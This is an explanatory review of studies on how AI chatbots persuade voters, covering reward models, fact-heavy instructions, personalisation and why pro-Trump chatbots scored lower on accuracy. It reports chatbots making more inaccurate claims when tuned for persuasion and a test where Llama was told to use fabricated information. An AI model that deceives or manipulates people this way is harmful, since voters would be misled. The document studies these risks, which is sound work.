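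The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' average of 7.3. Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint reports that it raised a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Companies' own models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike, so there was less to choose between. The Llama result matters for misuse because a group with modest resources could build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large company's safeguards.

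#### Instructions and information density

The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set, which told the chatbot only to be as persuasive as it could, moved people 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, for a total of 10.6. This was the largest gain of any strategy, and the next best added 1.4 points. Moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, both did worse than the basic instructions. The researchers caution that human persuaders might do better with these methods, since people may find an AI's empathy less convincing.

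Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose when they encouraged the chatbot to use facts, which supports the Canadian and Polish finding that persuasion fell when the chatbot was kept from using them. The instructions in the Hackenburg study didn't forbid the chatbot to reason, so the criticism of the no-facts condition doesn't apply there. However, the two papers aren't fully independent, since Lin and Rand worked on both.

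The researchers propose information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, as the mechanism. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instructions and fewer than ten under the others. If the relationship were causal, 15 extra claims would add about 4.5 points. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among companies' own models.

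The link between the number of claims and persuasion is only correlational, however. Chatbots received their instructions at random, so the instructions caused both the extra claims and the extra persuasion, but nobody randomised the number of claims while holding everything else constant. Instructions to use evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or structure its arguments more clearly, and either could persuade people. Across the instructions, the correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain. Participants' reports of how much they learned show a similar pattern, which makes it more plausible that the extra claims persuaded people but doesn't prove it.

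Hackenburg and colleagues also link the idea to earlier research on human campaigning, which found that information persuaded voters more when it was about candidates they knew less about. That would fit the election team's conjecture that the American effect was smaller because voters were familiar with Trump.

#### Personalisation

The levers study estimated the effect of personalisation much more precisely than the Polish experiment could. It tested three methods: giving the chatbot the participant's initial rating and reasons, fine-tuning it on personalised conversations, and using a reward model that took account of personal details such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

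The two papers are compatible, because a gain of 0.43 points per chatbot would be less than one point between opposing chatbots, and the Polish interval of −6.0 to 2.9 includes a loss of that size. Personalisation probably helps a little, but the Polish experiment was too small to detect it.

A 2025 trial by Salvi and colleagues found personalisation more useful than the larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues did. The larger study cites that trial among research that stresses the danger of tailored AI persuasion. Differences in the task or in the personal details could explain the gap. Sample size could too, because small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overstate it. The larger study is the better guide for political issues discussed in a survey, and it gives little support to the fear that a chatbot's main advantage is knowing about the person it is talking to.

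#### Persuasion and accuracy

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings of a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

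The information instructions made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under those instructions, compared with 78 per cent under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The newer GPT-4o was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The reward model reduced accuracy by 2.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning, which had barely affected persuasion, raised it by 4.9 points.

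Larger and newer models were not necessarily more accurate. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

Because participants were randomly assigned to different instructions, models or post-training, these comparisons show the causal effects of those differences. They don't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones did not predict persuasion. A chatbot instructed to make many claims may produce more inaccurate ones because it runs out of well-supported claims, for example when it makes 25 in a few minutes.

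The researchers tested deception more directly by telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. But the share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary information instructions, and a proper test of deception would need a much larger difference in accuracy.

The researchers estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, instructions, post-training and personalisation. They used part of the data to identify the best combinations and the rest to estimate their effect, so that chance results would not inflate the estimate. Such a chatbot would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation (30 per cent of 22.5 claims), compared with about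 one (16 per cent of 5.6 claims) for the average version.

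## How accurate were the chatbots, and why did accuracy differ by side?

Lin and colleagues instructed the baseline chatbots to be fact-based and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards against false statements. They used Sonar Huge, a Perplexity model that can search the web, to rate each chatbot message from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and briefly explain the rating.

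The supplement from Lin and colleagues includes extracts from messages rated for accuracy. One pro-Harris message, which contrasted Harris's defence of abortion rights with the restrictions that followed Trump's policies, scored 100. Another scored 25 because it described Harris as a supporter of Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance that she had dropped by 2024. A pro-Trump message scored 95 for explaining a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets people still own). Another, suggesting that Trump's policies could help businesses develop cleaner technology, scored 20 because his administration had rolled back more than 100 environmental regulations and left the Paris climate agreement.

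### The gap between the two sides

The chatbots were mostly accurate on average, but those arguing for the right-leaning candidate scored lower in all three countries. The gap was by far the largest in the US, at 22.5 points over whole conversations.

It was wider still at the start. Lin and colleagues fitted a regression to 8,134 American messages, numbered from 0 for the chatbot's first message to 3 for its last. Their coefficients imply

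gap = 2 × (17.3 − 4.3 × message number)

so the difference shrank from about 35 points to about 9. Nearly all of the narrowing came from the pro-Trump chatbot, which became more accurate as the conversation went on, while the pro-Harris chatbot started high and had little room to improve.

The table gives the average scores that the team's regressions imply, with gaps calculated before rounding.

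| Messages | Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski chatbot | Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first message | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| United States, last message | 92 | 83 | 9 |
| Canada, baseline | 82 | 80 | 2 |
| Canada, no facts | 80 | 72 | 7 |
| Poland, baseline | 82 | 75 | 6 |
| Poland, no facts | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Poland, non-personalised | 83 | 71 | 12 |
| Poland, non-specific | 81 | 74 | 7 |

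The Canadian baseline gap ranged from 1.4 points for Llama to 2.9 for GPT. In Poland it was 5.0 for DeepSeek and 7.6 for GPT.

In the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelics, accuracy did not differ significantly by side. The chatbot arguing for the measure scored 1.0 point lower than the one arguing against it, with an interval from 2.8 points lower to 0.9 higher. The median score was 90.

### Twelve other models

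The American experiment used a single chatbot system, so the gap might have been specific to that system. To check, the team took the stored instructions and opening answers of 400 participants, 100 for each combination of candidate and topic type. They had 12 other models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, write a first reply to each, and Sonar Huge scored the replies for accuracy.

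All 12 models were less accurate when arguing for Trump, by 48.7 points on average (44.9 to 52.5). Because this figure covers only first replies, when the experiment's gap was widest, it isn't comparable to the experiment's overall gap of 22.5 points. A fairer comparison is with the experiment's 35-point gap for first messages, though that is only an estimate from a straight-line regression.

The original system averaged 66 on first replies, while the 12 models ranged from 38 (Llama3.3-70b) to 62 (Qwen2.5-72b). GPT-4o on its own scored 54, so adding Perplexity's search probably helped. But a Perplexity model also did the scoring, which may have favored a chatbot that used Perplexity's search.

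This check makes it unlikely that one company's model caused the gap. It can't show whether the scoring was fair, since the same model scored every reply.

### How far to trust the scores

Lin and colleagues tested Perplexity's ratings on 207 news articles that an internal Facebook algorithm had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers had already rated the articles for an earlier study. Perplexity's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the professionals' average, though averaging raises the correlation by removing some of each person's error. The correlation with individual fact-checkers was 0.69, still slightly higher than the 0.62 between the fact-checkers themselves.

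The AI was more accurate on articles about which the professionals were unanimous. Among those 114 articles, it had a 97 per cent chance of scoring a true article higher than one that was not true. Among the other 93, the chance was 79 per cent.

For a second test, the team recruited 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to judge the AI's ratings of 80 statements from the American conversations. About 20 people judged each rating, and their average agreement was above the midpoint of a six-point scale for all 80. Lin and colleagues conclude that bias in the scoring can't explain the gap between the Trump and Harris chatbots.

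Both tests have weaknesses, though these are inferred from the published methods and examples, and the team did not test for them. News articles differ from chatbot messages, which mix facts with praise and advice. The articles came from a 2021 study, so a model with web search might have found published fact-checks of some of them. The news-article test also used Sonar Pro, whereas Sonar Huge scored the American messages. A scorer can also agree well with professionals overall and still be slightly harsher on one party.

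The panel judged real chatbot statements, but only after seeing the AI's verdict and explanation. People may accept a confident explanation they would never have reached themselves, especially when it appears to rest on evidence. Average agreement was 4.37, less than a point above the midpoint of 3.5, and averaging Democrats with Republicans could hide a split between them. A better test would have given professional fact-checkers a sample of the messages without the AI's scores, which is closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues did in the levers study.

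#### What a low score means

A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* asked whether a claim such as "Trump managed the pandemic competently" can be fact-checked. The researchers replied that claims about character rested on factual claims that were inaccurate, "or at least could be interpreted as such".

The published examples only partly support that reply. A pro-Harris message praising her transparency scored 0, and the explanation began by calling it subjective and heavily biased. A pro-Trump message on school choice scored 20, largely because it left out criticism of the policy. Neither explanation identified a plainly false statement in the printed extract, though the scores seem to cover longer messages. One-sided messages didn't always score low, since the explanation for the tax message that scored 95 also called it biased.

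The Canadian no-facts condition raises the same problem. Those chatbots used almost no evidence, yet they scored about five points lower for accuracy than the baseline chatbots, and the gap between the candidates more than tripled. Comparing a candidate to a gardener can hardly be false in the ordinary sense. The scorer may have marked down vague praise, and more so for Poilievre than for Carney.

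A message can score high for accuracy and still be unfair. One pro-Trump message that scored 90 encouraged the participant to wonder whether to trust the election system. Rand told Waldron that arguments made from accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

Research from 2026 gives another reason for caution, because it suggests that two AI models can agree with each other more than with human experts. A second AI scorer would therefore be a weak check on the first. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.7 million fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to Perplexity and to Grok, xAI's chatbot. *Fact-check?* (2026), a later study of Grok's verdicts, reports that they found Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 57.9 per cent of 188 posts, using the categories true, false and uncertain. In the later study, Perplexity confirmed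 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones, leaving out posts it couldn't resolve. The samples and categories differ, so the two studies' figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Why the right-leaning chatbots scored lower

The researchers attribute the gap to the models reflecting what people post online. Pennycook links it to the repeated finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information than those on the left. Rand similarly argues in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that if the internet contains more inaccurate right-leaning claims, a model that learns from it will pick them up. Vargiu and Nai also attribute the uneven accuracy to imbalances in what the models "know".

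The 12-model check fits this account, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text. The gap also ran the same way in all three countries, which fits too. But none of the experiments changed a model's training data or traced a false claim to its source.

The amount of right-leaning text in a model's training data could matter as well as its accuracy. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Ceron and colleagues, who found that most of the political content they classified in English training data leaned left. A model trained on fewer good right-leaning arguments might make weaker claims for that side, even if the right-leaning text in its training data was no less accurate than the left-leaning text. *Polistemics* (2026), a study of how language models pass on political information, notes that their knowledge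 varies by party and by model.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment with AI fact-checkers. The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, limited each to certain web sources, and had them judge headlines. Both got most headlines right, but the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate in both of the paper's studies. The researchers attribute accuracy partly to the permitted sources. This supports the idea that source material matters, although the difference in judging headlines was much smaller than 22 points.

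Source material alone does not easily explain why the American gap was so much larger than the Canadian one. Both experiments used GPT models, and the text these models learn from about Canadian politics is also largely in English. The American conversations about character do not explain it either. The gap in those conversations was about 25 points, but the regression still implies a gap of about 18 points in conversations about policy.

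Something about Trump may explain much of the difference. Rand told Scientific American that the pro-Trump model stood out even among the right-leaning ones. It is harder to defend a candidate's honesty or consistency if the public record contains many counterexamples, and a chatbot that repeats a candidate's claims will also repeat the false ones. The experiments can't separate this from a general left–right difference, because they tested only one pair of candidates in each country, and the chatbot systems and instructions varied between countries. Testing several candidates from each party with the same chatbot would help separate the two explanations.

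The remaining possibility is that the scorer is biased. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* cites a finding by Röttger and colleagues that models writing about debated issues align closely with US Democrats. Perplexity's model might lean the same way, or its web searches might turn up more sources critical of Trump. The result on psychedelics is slight evidence against a general bias towards liberal positions, but views on drugs don't divide people as neatly as views on Trump do.

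A modest bias could produce the whole Canadian gap of about two points, but only a very large one could produce the American gap. The agreement with fact-checkers and the mixed panel makes a bias that large unlikely. The pro-Trump chatbots were therefore probably less accurate, partly because of the models' source material and Trump's own record, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Did inaccuracy make the chatbots more persuasive?

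Lin and colleagues found no association between how accurate a conversation was and how persuasive it was. The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one and, if anything, less persuasive. In Canada and Poland, the less accurate chatbot was not clearly more persuasive either. In the US, conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than those about character.

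Rand told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The election experiments are consistent with that but can't establish it, because the team did not randomise accuracy. The two American chatbots differed in accuracy, but they also argued for different candidates and faced different opponents. The pro-Trump chatbot might have persuaded even fewer people if it had made only true claims.

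The participants also influenced what the chatbots wrote, which complicates this analysis as it did the analysis of persuasion strategies. If sceptical voters prompted more careful messages, the data would link accuracy with less persuasion even if accuracy didn't make messages less persuasive. If they prompted more false claims instead, accuracy would look more persuasive than it is. Errors in the accuracy scores would also tend to obscure a real relationship. A referee suggested testing the effect of misinformation by deliberately adding or removing it, which the team left to future research.

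The levers study found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but that doesn't settle the question either. Later experiments on conspiracy theories come closer. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared AI that argued for conspiracy theories with AI that argued against them. People were not inherently less susceptible to the AI that argued for them, although debunking produced more large changes in belief. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

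False claims can help a chatbot with a weak case even if they are no more persuasive than true ones, because the chatbot may have few true claims to offer. Most candidates for national office have real policies and achievements, so requiring accuracy would probably make a campaign chatbot lose less of its persuasiveness than one promoting a conspiracy theory. The loss would be greatest on the issues where the candidate's record is weakest. Researchers could measure it by keeping the candidate and the issue the same and randomly deciding whether a fact-checker removes false claims before the voter sees them.
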